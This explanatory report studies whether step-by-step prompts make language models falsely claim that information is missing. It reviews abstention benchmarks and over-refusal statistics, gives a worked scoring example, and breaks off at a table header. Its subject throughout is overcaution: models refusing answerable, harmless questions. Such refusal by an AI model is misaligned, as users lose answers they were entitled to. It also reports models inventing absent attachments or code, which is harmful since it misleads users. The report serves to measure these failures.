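# Why step-by-step prompts can make language models claim that information is missing

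## What a hallucinated refusal is and where reasoning prompts come in

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes decline to answer a question by claiming that information is missing when it isn't. In an invented example, a user writes, "The ferry leaves Harwick at 14:10 and the crossing takes 35 minutes. When does it arrive?" and asks for only the answer. The model replies "14:45", which is right. The user then sends the same question with "Let's think step by step" added at the end. The model now writes that it will first find the departure time in the passage and then the length of the crossing, and it ends with "Please provide the passage", although there is no separate passage and the question can be answered without one.

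The second reply is a hallucinated refusal, which means that the model declines to answer an answerable question and wrongly claims that information is missing. A question is answerable if its answer follows from the prompt or is a settled fact that one can expect the model to know. Researchers usually call content that a model makes up a "hallucination", and here the model makes up the gap in the information. The ferry question is also a lost answer, since the model answered it correctly without the reasoning but declined to answer it with the reasoning. Such failures are easy to overlook because asking for more context looks prudent. The direct evidence on whether the step-by-step instruction causes them is thin and points both ways.

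### Reasoning prompts and reasoning models

A chain-of-thought prompt (or reasoning prompt) makes a model write out its reasoning, called the reasoning trace, before it answers. A direct prompt contains the same question with a request for only the answer.

Chain-of-thought prompting comes in two forms, both from 2022. Wei and colleagues placed worked examples before the question, with solutions written out in steps for the model to imitate. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the examples and just added "Let's think step by step". On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, this raised the accuracy of an OpenAI model of the time from 10.4% to 40.7%. With eight worked examples, accuracy was 48.7%, compared with 15.6% for eight examples without the steps.

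The step-by-step prompt did not help with every kind of question. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the same model fell from 68.8% under the direct prompt to 64.6% under the step-by-step prompt. One failure that Kojima and colleagues print loosely resembles the ferry case. The question was what would be necessary for getting in shape. Under the direct prompt, the model picked "exercise", the correct option. Under the step-by-step prompt, it wrote a sensible paragraph about exercise, diet and sleep, then named three of the five options as its answer. This is not a hallucinated refusal, because the model did not claim that information was missing, but it did fail to commit to the answer it had given under the direct prompt.

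Their procedure would probably have hidden any real refusals. After the model wrote its reasoning, the researchers fed that text back with a phrase such as "Therefore, among A through E, the answer is", and their program kept the first letter or number in the output. Even if the model had just asked for a missing passage, the phrase would have pushed it towards an option, which would then have been marked right or wrong. The accuracy figures therefore don't show how common false claims of missing information were.

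A reasoning model differs from a chat model with a reasoning prompt in that it is trained to produce a long reasoning trace before answering, even without a prompt to do so. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, point out that a chat model without a chain of thought must decide whether to refuse before the first word of its response, while a reasoning model can decide over the course of its trace. In four open-source reasoning models, they found that fixing a particular trace made the outcome much less variable, so the trace has a causal influence on whether the model refuses. They studied harmful requests, though, and it is conjecture that false claims of missing information arise in the same way.

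Some current models can run with reasoning on or off. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen3-32B, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 among them. Switching reasoning on within one model gives a fairly clean comparison, unlike comparing a reasoning model with a different chat model, since those two will differ in much else about their training. Neither comparison's results automatically apply to an ordinary chat model with one sentence added to its prompt.

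### What counts as abstaining

*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the research, defines abstention as "the refusal to answer a query" and treats it as a spectrum. The survey adopts five types of wording from earlier work. The model may say that it cannot assist, dispute the query itself, lay out several perspectives without preferring any, answer cautiously with a disclaimer because it perceives a risk, or give no concrete answer because it lacks knowledge or certainty. Partial abstention mixes refusing and answering, as in "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be...". The survey classes ignoring or reframing the question as a failure to follow instructions, not as abstention.

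In this report, an abstention is any reply that withholds a definite answer, including "I don't know", "cannot be determined" and a request for more information. The grading instructions of *AbstentionBench* (2025), a large test of abstention, are similarly broad. Replies are classified by what they deliver. Li and colleagues do the same, because models sometimes announce a refusal and then do the task anyway, or the reverse. The reply "I can't see a passage, but the ferry arrives at 14:45" is therefore not an abstention, because it gives the user the answer even though it contains a false claim.

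The survey also describes when a system should abstain, using three values that each run from 0 to 1. For a query x and a candidate response y, a(x) is how answerable the query is, c(x, y) is the model's confidence in the response, and h is how well the query and response fit human values. The system should abstain completely if any value is 0 and answer if all three are 1. Between those extremes, the designer chooses a rule for combining them. In the ferry case, a(x) is 1 and human values give no reason to abstain, but the reply amounts to a claim that a(x) is 0.

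If the model's confidence really was low, abstaining could be defensible, and "I am not sure of my arithmetic" would have been an acceptable reply. "Please provide the passage" would still have been unacceptable because it sends the user to look for a document that does not exist.

### Checking the claim against the prompt

It helps to sort hallucinated refusals by the reason that the model gives, because each reason needs a different check.

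| What the reply claims | Typical wording | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| A passage or file is absent | "Please provide the passage" | Look for the text in the exact input that reached the model. If it is not there, see whether the question needs it. |
| The question is underspecified | "It depends on which one you mean" | Write down the competing readings. The claim fails if the prompt rules out all but one, or if all give the same answer. |
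| The matter cannot be determined | "There is not enough information to tell" | Derive the answer from the prompt, noting the sentence behind each step. One valid derivation refutes the claim. |
| The model lacks the knowledge | "I have no information about this" | See whether the prompt supplies the fact. If not, put the same question several times under a direct prompt. |

The last row is the weakest because it makes a claim about what the model knows, which we cannot always verify by reading the prompt. Repeated correct answers under a direct prompt are good evidence that the model has the knowledge, but a single correct answer to a true-or-false question is hardly any evidence, since a guess is right half the time.

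These rows roughly match distinctions researchers have drawn for other purposes. In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) classified refusals in public training data and divided "missing information" into four kinds. Missing context corresponds to the absent passage. Unknown information covers things nobody knows, such as future events. The other two are gaps in the model's knowledge, namely events after its training data ends and obscure facts the data never contained.

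*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) offers a test for claims about the prompt. A context is sufficient if and only if the question has a plausible answer given the information in that context. The test is practical for live traffic because the checker does not need to know the correct answer in advance. It can also run automatically. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one example, reached 93% accuracy on 115 deliberately difficult cases labeled by humans.

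In their worked cases, the question is where Bob was born. If the context gives New York as the birthplace of Bob's mother, that is insufficient, and a model that declines is right. If the context also includes the facts that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York, it is sufficient, because Bob's birthplace can be inferred. A model that then replies "the text does not say where Bob was born" is wrong to treat the information as missing, even though no sentence states it. Graders seem likely to make the same mistake, since a hurried annotator may search for that sentence and not find it.

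A question can also seem answerable when it isn't. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient by that definition, because there is a Paris in Texas. Adding a sentence about Ali taking a train from Paris to Marseille would make the information sufficient. Many users would find an objection about Texas pedantic, but it is not hallucinated. A test set meant to catch hallucinated refusals should leave such questions out, or at least have two people agree that only one reading is reasonable.

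The reason a model gives for abstaining may not be the reason it abstained. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) took questions that every leading model in their study answered correctly and introduced six types of flaw, including ambiguity, contradiction, false premises and missing information. They then required each model either to answer or to give a specific refusal code. Models could recognize that they should refuse without correctly identifying why. On the single-document version, GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the refusals it should have made, but it named the right kind of flaw just 54.1% of the time. It also refused more than 60% of the answerable questions, whose flaws were mild enough that a competent model should have resolved them. The table therefore classifies replies by what they claim, not by what caused them, and frequent replies of "please provide the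 passage" don't prove that a model has trouble reading passages.

### Refusals and errors that look similar

In a safety refusal, a model declines a request because it seems harmful. Von Recum and colleagues distinguish between "should not" and "cannot" refusals, and hallucinated refusals are the "cannot" kind. However, the wording of a refusal doesn't always show which kind it is. When Li and colleagues classified the reasons that models gave for turning down harmful requests, one category was a claimed lack of capability, such as missing access, tools or knowledge. "I don't have access to that" may therefore be a safety refusal. The simplest precaution is to test on clearly harmless questions, like the one about the ferry timetable.

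Some requests for more information are correct. If a user asks a model to fix a bug but forgets to paste the program, the model should say that the program is missing. Joren and colleagues similarly say that a model should ideally answer when the context and its own knowledge together suffice, and otherwise abstain, ask for more information, or both. If the ferry question left out the crossing time, the best reply would be "How long is the crossing?"

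The opposite error, inventing the missing detail and answering anyway, was more common in several tests. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that leading models abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of underspecified questions. Some noticed the gap while reasoning but still gave a definite answer. The imbalance is greater in programming. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) covers 17 models and 270 requests that no code could satisfy, and 54% of the responses were fabricated code. Only one of 1,547 responses to solvable control requests was a wrongful refusal. Trying to suppress false refusals in a coding assistant may therefore do little good and could lead to more fabrication.

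*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, describes a test of this opposite error using 500 prompts with missing attachments or unfilled placeholders. The model avoided inventing the missing content in 93.8% of cases. That is a good result, but it doesn't show how the model behaves when the attachment is present, since a model that always asked for the attachment would score 100%.

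Something similar happens with images. *VisionTrap* (2025) tests models on questions about pictures. The LLaVA model abstained on 96.7% of the unanswerable questions and 97.2% of the answerable ones, so its abstentions did not reflect an ability to tell the two apart.

### Other names for the same failure

"Hallucinated refusal" is not a settled term, and a search for it will miss most of the relevant work. Wen and colleagues use the terms "over-abstention" and "false abstention rate", which is the share of answerable questions on which a model abstains. They also list an "over-conservativeness score" for the same quantity. Muhamed and colleagues measure false refusals. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, coined "Abstention Inflation" for cases where adding an "Unknown" option leads models to abstain on questions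 they can solve. The models then mostly describe those questions as unanswerable.

"Over-refusal" is the least helpful of these labels. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) applies it to the refusal of "benign or answerable requests", which covers both safety refusals and false claims that information is missing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 treats over-refusal of benign requests, abstention on factual questions, and hallucinated inputs separately. The separation is useful because Mythos 5.1 rarely over-refused, while on factual questions without reference material it abstained less than its predecessor and gave more correct and more incorrect answers.

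Even the more careful terms are broader than "hallucinated refusal" because they do not require the model to make a false claim. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight current models on multiple-choice questions drawn from Arctic research papers, with "I abstain from answering" among the options. It counted every abstention as false when the correct answer was also among the options, and the rates ranged from 0.0% to 63.0%. But the models never saw the papers, so a model that abstained because it did not know an obscure finding had not denied any information it was given. ChatGPT Astra, the model with the 63.0% rate, also had the best overall score for answering correctly or abstaining when it should.

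## How to measure whether a reasoning prompt causes false refusals

A test for false refusals should ask the same model the same questions under the reasoning prompt and a direct prompt, then compare the replies question by question. A single reply like "Please provide the passage" does not show that the reasoning prompt was the cause, because the model might have given the same reply under the direct prompt on another try. The test also needs questions that the model ought to decline, because without them a prompt that made the model guess at everything would get a perfect score.

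### Choosing the questions

The test starts with answerable questions that are clearly harmless and have only one reasonable reading. Each question also has an unanswerable version, which leaves out one fact that the answer depends on. For the ferry question, this version omits the crossing time and keeps every other word the same, so any difference between the replies comes from the missing fact.

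*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of this kind for AI agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a file system. The two tasks in a pair differ by a single change to the instruction, the tools or the environment. A model gets credit for a pair only if it acts on the sound task and holds back on the flawed one, so a model that always acts or always refuses scores 0%. A model that decides at random scores at most 25% on average. These tests concern actions rather than reasoning prompts, but the scoring works equally well for questions.

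Deleting information does not always make a question unanswerable. *AbstentionBench* created unanswerable maths and science questions by cutting everything before the final question. One was how fast the top of a ladder is sliding when it is 3 metres above the ground, which can't be answered without the ladder's length and the speed of its foot. But the team dropped a set of web search queries after finding that many were answerable without their context. Someone should therefore check each shortened question for gaps that general knowledge would fill.

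It is also important to choose the questions before seeing any chain-of-thought results. Anthropic built one of its hallucination tests from prompts on which Claude Opus 4.6 had failed, and warns that this model scores lower on the test as a result. Choosing questions on which the reasoning prompt is already known to cause failures would similarly exaggerate its effect. Keeping only questions that the model answered correctly in one direct run causes a subtler problem, because the model will have answered some of them correctly by luck and will miss some on a second try under either prompt. Collecting fresh direct replies after the selection corrects for this.

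### Running the two prompts

Only the reasoning instruction should change between the prompts being compared. The model version, the system prompt, the temperature (the randomness setting), the order of any options and any permission to say "I don't know" should stay the same. The reply length limit should be high enough for the reasoning to finish.

The direct prompt and the chain-of-thought prompt also differ in how much room they leave the model to ask for a passage, because a direct prompt that demands only a number leaves very little. A third run, using the bare question with neither instruction, helps to separate this effect from the effect of reasoning. If the model abstains as often on the bare question as under the chain-of-thought prompt, the reasoning instruction is not causing the extra abstentions, and the demand for a short answer was probably reducing them under the direct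 prompt.

Replies also vary from one draw to the next. Liu and colleagues ran each task once per model, which is reasonable for estimating an average over hundreds of tasks but not enough to establish that a particular answer was lost. That requires perhaps five or ten replies to each question under each prompt. Comparing one direct run with another then shows how many questions switch between answer and abstention when nothing has changed. The replies to each question need to be averaged before any statistical test, since ten replies to one question are not ten independent questions.

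### Counting the outcomes

*Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (Madhusudhan, Yadav et al., 2024) introduced a table for this purpose, the Answerable-Unanswerable Confusion Matrix, which treats answering as the positive outcome and abstaining as the negative one.

| Model's reply | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | True positive (TP) | Cannot occur |
| Any other answer | False positive (FP) | False positive (FP) |
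| Abstention | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

Let A be the number of answerable questions and U the number of unanswerable ones. The paper defines four measures:

- Abstention rate = (FN + TN) / (A + U)
- Answerable accuracy = TP / A
- Unanswerable accuracy = TN / U, which is the correct-abstention rate
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of the model's answers that are correct

Two more measures are useful for studying false refusals:

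- False-abstention rate = FN / A
- Abstention precision = TN / (TN + FN), the share of abstentions that were warranted

The matrix counts an abstention on an answerable question as a false negative. *AbstentionBench* counts the same reply as a false positive, because it treats abstention as the positive outcome. "Precision" also describes the answers in Madhusudhan and colleagues' paper but the abstentions in *AbstentionBench*. The two precision scores can move in opposite directions, as in the following example.

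### A worked example

Suppose a tester has 200 answerable questions and 200 unanswerable versions, and gets these (invented) results.

| | Direct prompt | Chain-of-thought prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable: correct | 160 | 150 |
| Answerable: wrong | 30 | 14 |
| Answerable: abstained | 10 | 36 |
| Unanswerable: abstained | 80 | 120 |
| Unanswerable: answered | 120 | 80 |
| False-abstention rate | 5% | 18% |
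| Correct-abstention rate | 40% | 60% |
| Abstention precision | 88.9% | 76.9% |
| Answer precision | 51.6% | 61.5% |

The reasoning prompt made the model abstain on 40 more of the unanswerable questions and 26 more of the answerable ones. Abstention precision fell from 80 out of 90 to 120 out of 156. Answer precision rose because the model gave fewer wrong answers and attempted fewer unanswerable questions. Someone who read only the last row would conclude that the reasoning prompt was an improvement.

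Anthropic's system cards use a net score for factual questions, which is the number of correct answers minus incorrect ones, with abstentions counting as zero. On the answerable questions here, the net score would rise from 130 to 136. The score is sensible if wrong answers are harmful, but it would not reveal false refusals.

Accuracy on the answerable questions fell by only 5 points, from 80% to 75%. The tester can see how large the problem is by comparing the model's answers to each question under the two prompts.

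| Direct prompt | Correct with reasoning | Wrong with reasoning | Abstained with reasoning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 137 | 3 | 20 | 160 |
| Wrong | 11 | 10 | 9 | 30 |
| Abstained | 2 | 1 | 7 | 10 |
| Total | 150 | 14 | 36 | 200 |

The model lost 20 answers, one in eight of those it had gotten right with the direct prompt. Reasoning also turned 3 correct answers into wrong ones, but it produced 13 correct answers where the direct prompt had not. The net loss is therefore 10, so comparing the two accuracy scores would hide half of the lost answers.

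The other 16 abstentions are less concerning. In 9 cases, the model replaced a wrong answer with an abstention, which may well be better for the user. In 7 cases, it abstained under both prompts, so the reasoning instruction made no difference.

McNemar's test measures whether chance could explain the change, using only the questions on which the model switched between answering and abstaining. Here the model switched to abstaining on 29 questions (20 + 9) and to answering on 3 (2 + 1). If the prompt had no effect, switches in either direction would be equally likely. The test statistic is the squared difference between the two counts divided by their total, (29 − 3)² / (29 + 3) = 21.1, without the continuity correction that some software applies. A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level, and a value of at least 21.1 would occur by chance about four times in a million.

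When few questions switch between an answer and an abstention, an exact version of the test is safer. Even if the prompt removes no abstentions, it must add at least six to reach the 5% significance level. Detecting rare failures also takes many questions. If 200 questions produce no hallucinated refusals, the true rate could still be about 1.5%, which would mean thousands a day in a busy product.

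Abstention precision also depends on the share of questions that are unanswerable. In the example, half are, but most real users ask questions that have answers. If only one question in twenty were unanswerable and the false-abstention and correct-abstention rates stayed the same, abstention precision would be about 30% under the direct prompt and 15% under the reasoning prompt. About 85% of abstentions under the reasoning prompt would then be unwarranted. Reporting the two rates is therefore more useful than reporting precision alone.

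A significant result shows that the change of prompt increased false abstentions, but not that all 36 were hallucinated refusals. Some replies may have expressed low confidence without claiming that information was missing, so someone has to read them and check their reasons. For the lost answers, rerunning the question without an exit option also helps show whether the model can still produce the answer.

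### How labelling goes wrong

All these figures depend on sorting replies correctly into answers and abstentions. The most basic error is to count every reply that a program cannot read as a refusal. Chain-of-thought replies are longer and less uniform, so they are more likely to be cut off at the length limit or to put the answer where the program cannot detect it. A measured rise in refusals may therefore be only a rise in formatting failures.

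Unreadable replies need their own category, and the tester should report how many each prompt produces. *AbstentionBench* gives an example in which a reasoning model called s1.1 received a biology question without its context, reasoned at length, and gave only an asterisk as its final answer. The benchmark lists this as a failure to abstain, and another scoring program might have called it a refusal, but it is neither. Forcing the model to choose an option afterwards, as Kojima and colleagues did, creates the opposite error by turning real abstentions into answers.

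Multiple-choice tests can also blur what counts as a false refusal, even though the model either picks the "I don't know" option or does not. Madhusudhan and colleagues offered a single option that read "I Don't Know/None of the above", so picking it could mean either that the model didn't know the answer or that it judged all the other options wrong. Only the second meaning resembles a hallucinated refusal when the right option is on the list, and the data cannot separate the two. In one of their experiments, the model also rated its confidence from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted every answer rated 3 or less as an abstention. That is a reasonable way to study confidence, but the resulting count of abstentions includes replies in which the model chose an answer.

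Hedged answers are harder to classify. "It arrives at 14:45, assuming no delays" is a definite answer and should not count as an abstention. *AbstentionBench* uses a second language model to judge the replies and instructs it to count expressions of uncertainty as abstention, and in some cases even an approximate answer with a disclaimer. This suits a benchmark that is mainly about unanswerable questions, where a caveat is welcome. On answerable questions, it could inflate the false-abstention rate, especially for step-by-step replies that include assumptions.

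The judge is Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta, and its labels matched the human labels 88% of the time. Three of the researchers produced the human labels by sorting 300 replies into full, partial and no abstention, and they discussed every disagreement. They used half of the replies to refine the judge and the other half to test it.

| Judge | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
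| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 88% | 86% | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 88% | 94% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 96% | 77% |

Precision is the share of replies marked as abstentions that were real abstentions, and recall is the share of real abstentions that the judge found. The team chose the smallest model because it had the best recall and was cheap to run. One of the other two would probably be better for measuring false refusals, because the published figures imply that the small judge marked about 9% of ordinary answers as abstentions, compared with about 2% for GPT-4o.

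A 9% error rate matters a great deal when real abstentions are rare. In the worked example, the small judge would give false-abstention rates of about 13% and 22%, instead of the true 5% and 18%. The direct prompt's measured rate would be more than double its true rate, and the gap between the prompts would shrink from 13 points to about 10.

The 88% figure may not apply to step-by-step replies. The labelled sample came from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, neither of which is a reasoning model, and it covered only general questions, not the maths and science sets. If the judge makes more mistakes on long replies than on short ones, the two prompts will appear to differ even where they don't. The *AbstentionBench* judge's prompt also includes a label for whether the model should have abstained. It includes a warning that this label can be noisy, but the label could still bias the judge towards the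 expected verdict and hide false refusals. It is safer to withhold the label and have people check a sample of replies from each prompt.

The results also depend on whether the judge sees the model's reasoning or only its final answer. *AbstentionBench* normally showed the judge only the final answer. When it added the reasoning traces of two models, s1.1 and a version of DeepSeek R1, recall rose and precision fell. In its trace for the ladder question, s1.1 writes several times that the ladder's length is not given, tries various lengths, and then chooses option B. A judge that reads the trace may count this as an abstention, although the user gets a definite and unfounded answer. On an answerable question, passing doubt in the trace ("Wait, maybe I missed it") can similarly make a good answer look like a false refusal.

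The comparison between prompts is especially easy to skew when a chain-of-thought prompt is tested on an ordinary chat model, because the reasoning and the answer arrive as one text. A judge that receives the whole reply reads both under the chain-of-thought prompt but only an answer under the other. To avoid this, both prompts can require a final line that begins with "Answer:", and the judge can be given only that line. The reasoning is worth labelling separately, since it may show where the false claim first appeared.

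Judges also disagree with one another. In Muhamed and colleagues' *RefusalBench*, four language models checked the same rewritten questions for quality. On questions about a single passage, agreement between pairs of models ranged from 0.06 to 0.44 on Cohen's kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement). The models approved 91.0% of their own rewrites and 82.1% of those by other models. Checking rewrites is a different task from spotting abstentions, but this result is a good reason not to let the model under test judge its own replies.

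### False refusals about supplied text

*RefusalBench* is the most useful source on false refusals of questions about a supplied text. Muhamed and colleagues started with 100 questions, each with a passage that contained the answer. Language models then added a flaw to the question or passage by following one of 176 instructions. The flaws included the four types already mentioned, mismatches in the level of detail, and requests for an opinion that the facts could not settle. Each type came in three strengths. The model being tested should still answer if the flaw is low-strength, but refuse if it is medium or high.

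In the paper's own example, the question is when the East India Company took control of India, and the passage says that the company gained a foothold there in 1611. The rewritten question refers only to "the company", and the passage now adds that the Dutch East India Company set up posts in India during the same period. Either company could be meant, so the model should refuse. (The original is itself a little loose, since a foothold is not control, and a strict reader might decline that as well.)

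A rewrite entered the benchmark only if all four checking models approved it. A human expert then examined 180 of the single-passage items and accepted 93.1%. The finished set has 1,600 items, of which 536 have low-strength flaws and count as answerable. A second set has 1,506 items with ten passages per question, about half of them irrelevant. The expert accepted 88.3% of a sample from this set.

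The table gives the share of answerable questions that each model refused and the share of unanswerable questions that it answered.

| Model | False refusals, one passage | Missed refusals, one passage | False refusals, ten passages | Missed refusals, ten passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 17.8% | 21.5% | 32.9% | 47.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.5% | 15.0% | 28.7% | 47.1% |
| Nova Premier | 29.3% | 15.7% | 20.7% | 53.7% |
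| Nova Pro | 29.3% | 13.6% | 79.6% | 10.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 32.2% | 10.9% | 26.4% | 47.0% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 33.0% | 11.0% | 42.4% | 35.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.7% | 10.1% | 53.6% | 29.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 42.3% | 11.6% | 41.1% | 37.4% |
| GPT-4o | 62.8% | 4.3% | 89.1% | 6.0% |

Newer models have since replaced all of these. Among the models tested, those that rarely refused by mistake tended to miss more of the refusals they should have made, and the correlation between the two error rates was −0.78 on the single-passage set. Much of the variation therefore seems to reflect how cautious each model is, which is the reason to include unanswerable questions. The two dedicated reasoning models, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, are far apart, so the table contains no evidence that reasoning models as a group refuse more.

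The models' most common reason for a false refusal was that information was missing, even though the prompt told them to prefer any other applicable reason. Averaged over all the models in the study, 21% of replies to answerable single-passage questions made this claim, which is about three fifths of all the false refusals. With ten passages, the figure was 22%. Other false refusals came from ambiguities that the passage resolved. For instance, some models declined financial questions about "banks" when the context made the meaning clear.

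These rates are almost certainly higher than an ordinary user would see. Every answerable question had a small flaw added to it, and the prompt described seven refusal codes in detail, which encouraged the model to look for reasons to refuse. The rates are evidence that models can wrongly deny having information they were given, not an estimate of how often they do so in normal use.

*RefusalBench* also includes one test of reasoning within a single model. The researchers gave Claude 4 Sonnet a budget of 0, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens (pieces of words) for thinking before it replied. As the budget rose, the share of unanswerable questions that it refused for the right reason was 73.0%, 73.9%, 73.0% and 71.9%. Accuracy on the answerable questions fell from 57.7% to 56.1%. Muhamed and colleagues call the effect negligible, which is fair given the standard error of 1.7 points on the refusal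 score. But these are totals, so the 1.6-point fall in accuracy could hide a larger number of lost answers, partly offset by gains on other questions. The prompt also contained no step-by-step instruction.

### What the tests in system cards cover

AI companies publish system cards, which report the tests they ran on a model before release. The section on "missing-context hallucinations" in Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers only whether a model invents material that is absent, not whether it claims that material is missing when it is present.

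There are two sets of 500 prompts. The first contains requests that the model has no tool to carry out, such as running code or reading a file, so the honest reply is that it can't. The second, called the missing-reference set, contains the prompts described earlier, which refer to absent attachments or have unfilled placeholders.

Mythos 5 avoided inventing a result in 87% of the tool prompts, compared with 95% for Claude Opus 4.8. For missing references, the rates were 82% and 91%. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 tends to attempt an answer rather than decline. This gave it more correct answers on factual questions but led it to make things up when the context was missing.

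None of the tests in the card's honesty section supplies a document and counts how often the model denies having it. The card describes its main honesty tests as the same ones Anthropic used for previous models, so the cards for those models probably lack such a test too.

The missing-reference prompts could become a paired test. For each prompt that mentions an absent attachment, a tester would write a second version with the attachment included, run both versions with and without the reasoning instruction, and count the requests for attachments that were already included.

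## What published comparisons found about reasoning and abstention

Two of the main studies of abstention appear to disagree about the effect of reasoning. Madhusudhan and colleagues concluded that step-by-step prompts help models abstain when they should. *AbstentionBench* reports that training models to reason makes them less likely to abstain when they should. Both conclusions concern unanswerable questions, but hallucinated refusals happen on answerable ones. The false-abstention rate on answerable questions can be calculated from the figures Madhusudhan and colleagues published, and it rose under the reasoning prompt for every model on every dataset.

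### Reasoning prompts in chat models

Madhusudhan and colleagues built Abstain-QA, a set of 2,900 multiple-choice questions. It has 1,000 questions from MMLU, a test of school and professional subjects, and 1,000 from Pop-QA, which covers simple facts about people and works. The other 900 are new questions about the ragas (roughly, scales) of South Indian Carnatic music. Half of the questions are answerable. In the other half, the researchers replaced the correct option with a plausible wrong one. Every question also has an exit option, the combined "I Don't Know/None of the above", which lets the model avoid choosing an answer.

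Six chat models, all now old, answered every question under both a direct prompt and a chain-of-thought prompt. The direct prompt told the model to pick an option without explaining its choice. The chain-of-thought prompt told it to list every point it considered before picking. In the standard version of both prompts, the exit option was available but not encouraged.

The paper gives the overall abstention rate and the correct-abstention rate, but not the false-abstention rate. Since half of the questions are answerable, the missing figure follows from the other two:

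False-abstention rate = 2 × overall abstention rate − correct-abstention rate

For GPT-4 Turbo on Carnatic music, this gives 7.8% under the direct prompt (2 × 20.3% − 32.8%) and 39.9% under the reasoning prompt (2 × 53.5% − 67.1%). The next table shows results averaged over all six models under the standard prompts.

| Dataset | Measure | Direct prompt | Reasoning prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnatic music | Correct answers to answerable questions | 35.5% | 29.3% |
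| | False-abstention rate | 4.2% | 28.4% |
| | Correct-abstention rate | 16.3% | 42.1% |
| MMLU | Correct answers to answerable questions | 65.2% | 67.0% |
| | False-abstention rate | 3.8% | 7.4% |
| | Correct-abstention rate | 16.0% | 29.2% |
| Pop-QA | Correct answers to answerable questions | 91.6% | 85.5% |
| | False-abstention rate | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| | Correct-abstention rate | 54.7% | 74.4% |

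With the reasoning prompt, accuracy on the answerable questions fell for all six models on both Carnatic music and Pop-QA, and rose for five of the six on MMLU. According to the paper's discussion, the prompt raised this accuracy on every dataset except Carnatic music, with Mistral 7B as an inconsistent case, but the published Pop-QA figures contradict this.

On Carnatic music, the reasoning prompt raised correct abstentions by about 26 percentage points and false abstentions by about 24. The models abstained much more often but became hardly any better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Madhusudhan and colleagues conjecture that this happened because the subject was unfamiliar, which seems likely. Under the direct prompt, three of the models scored between 25.7% and 28.8% on the answerable questions, close to the 25% expected from picking at random among the four real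 options. Many of the new abstentions probably replaced lucky guesses, in which case "I don't know" was accurate.

The Pop-QA results are harder to excuse because the models answered 84% to 96% of the answerable questions correctly under the direct prompt. Mistral 7B's accuracy fell from 84.4% to 71.2%, and its false-abstention rate rose by the same 13.2 points, from 9.0% to 22.2%. Its share of wrong answers stayed at 6.6%, so the net effect was to replace correct answers with false abstentions. GPT-3.5 Turbo shows the same pattern on a smaller scale, with accuracy falling from 96.0% to 89.8% and false abstentions rising from zero to 5.6%.

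These are totals, so they don't show how many individual answers each model lost. They also don't show that the models claimed information was missing. The researchers scored only the option that the model picked, not its reasoning.

The effect may also depend on whether the prompt contains examples. The researchers repeated the MMLU test on two models with five examples in the prompt. For GPT-4 Turbo, reasoning raised correct abstentions from 34.2% to 43.6% and false abstentions only from 4.2% to 5.0%. For Mistral 7B, it lowered correct abstentions from 18.6% to 17.8% and raised false ones from 13.0% to 15.8%.

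Telling a model to abstain has a similar drawback. In the harshest version of the prompt, the user begs the model to avoid mistakes and says that errors will lead to prison and a fine. Without a reasoning instruction, this prompt raised GPT-4 Turbo's correct-abstention rate on questions about Carnatic music from 32.8% to 62.2%, but it also raised the false-abstention rate from 7.8% to 30.8% and lowered accuracy on answerable questions from 48.0% to 38.4%. With the reasoning prompt added, the model correctly abstained on 85.3% of the unanswerable questions but wrongly declined about half of the answerable ones.

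In *Answering the Wrong Question*, Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues (2026) report that asking models for numbered reasoning steps lowered abstention accuracy by 2.6% on average. They tested this in a side experiment, running five existing abstention methods with and without the request on four models and nine datasets. The paper mainly proposes Trace Inversion, a new method for deciding when a model should abstain.

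The size of this drop is uncertain because the published averages for each method imply about 2.3 percentage points, while the published results for individual models imply about 5.1. The overall score fell for all 20 combinations of model and method, but scores on some single datasets did not. For instance, one method's score rose from 72.2% to 75.5% on unanswerable maths problems with a DeepSeek model.

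The drop is harder to interpret. Abstention accuracy is the share of questions on which the method rejected the model's answer when it was wrong or kept it when it was correct. A lower score could therefore come from more false abstentions, from more missed ones, or even from better answers. If reasoning turns a wrong answer into a correct one and the method still rejects it, the rejection that counted as a success under the direct prompt now counts as an error.

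These methods also leave the decision to decline to software around the model. One rejects an answer if the model assigned too low a probability to its words. Another asks the model whether its answer is true, and a third checks whether the model changes its answer after reading an argument for a different one. The experiment therefore measures how well the software detects wrong answers, and a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that any model replied with something like "Please provide the passage". Two of the four models are also reasoning models, which probably reasoned under both prompts.

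### Training models to reason

*AbstentionBench* compares two reasoning models with the chat models from which their developers built them.

| Model | Accuracy | Correct-abstention rate |
|---|---|---|
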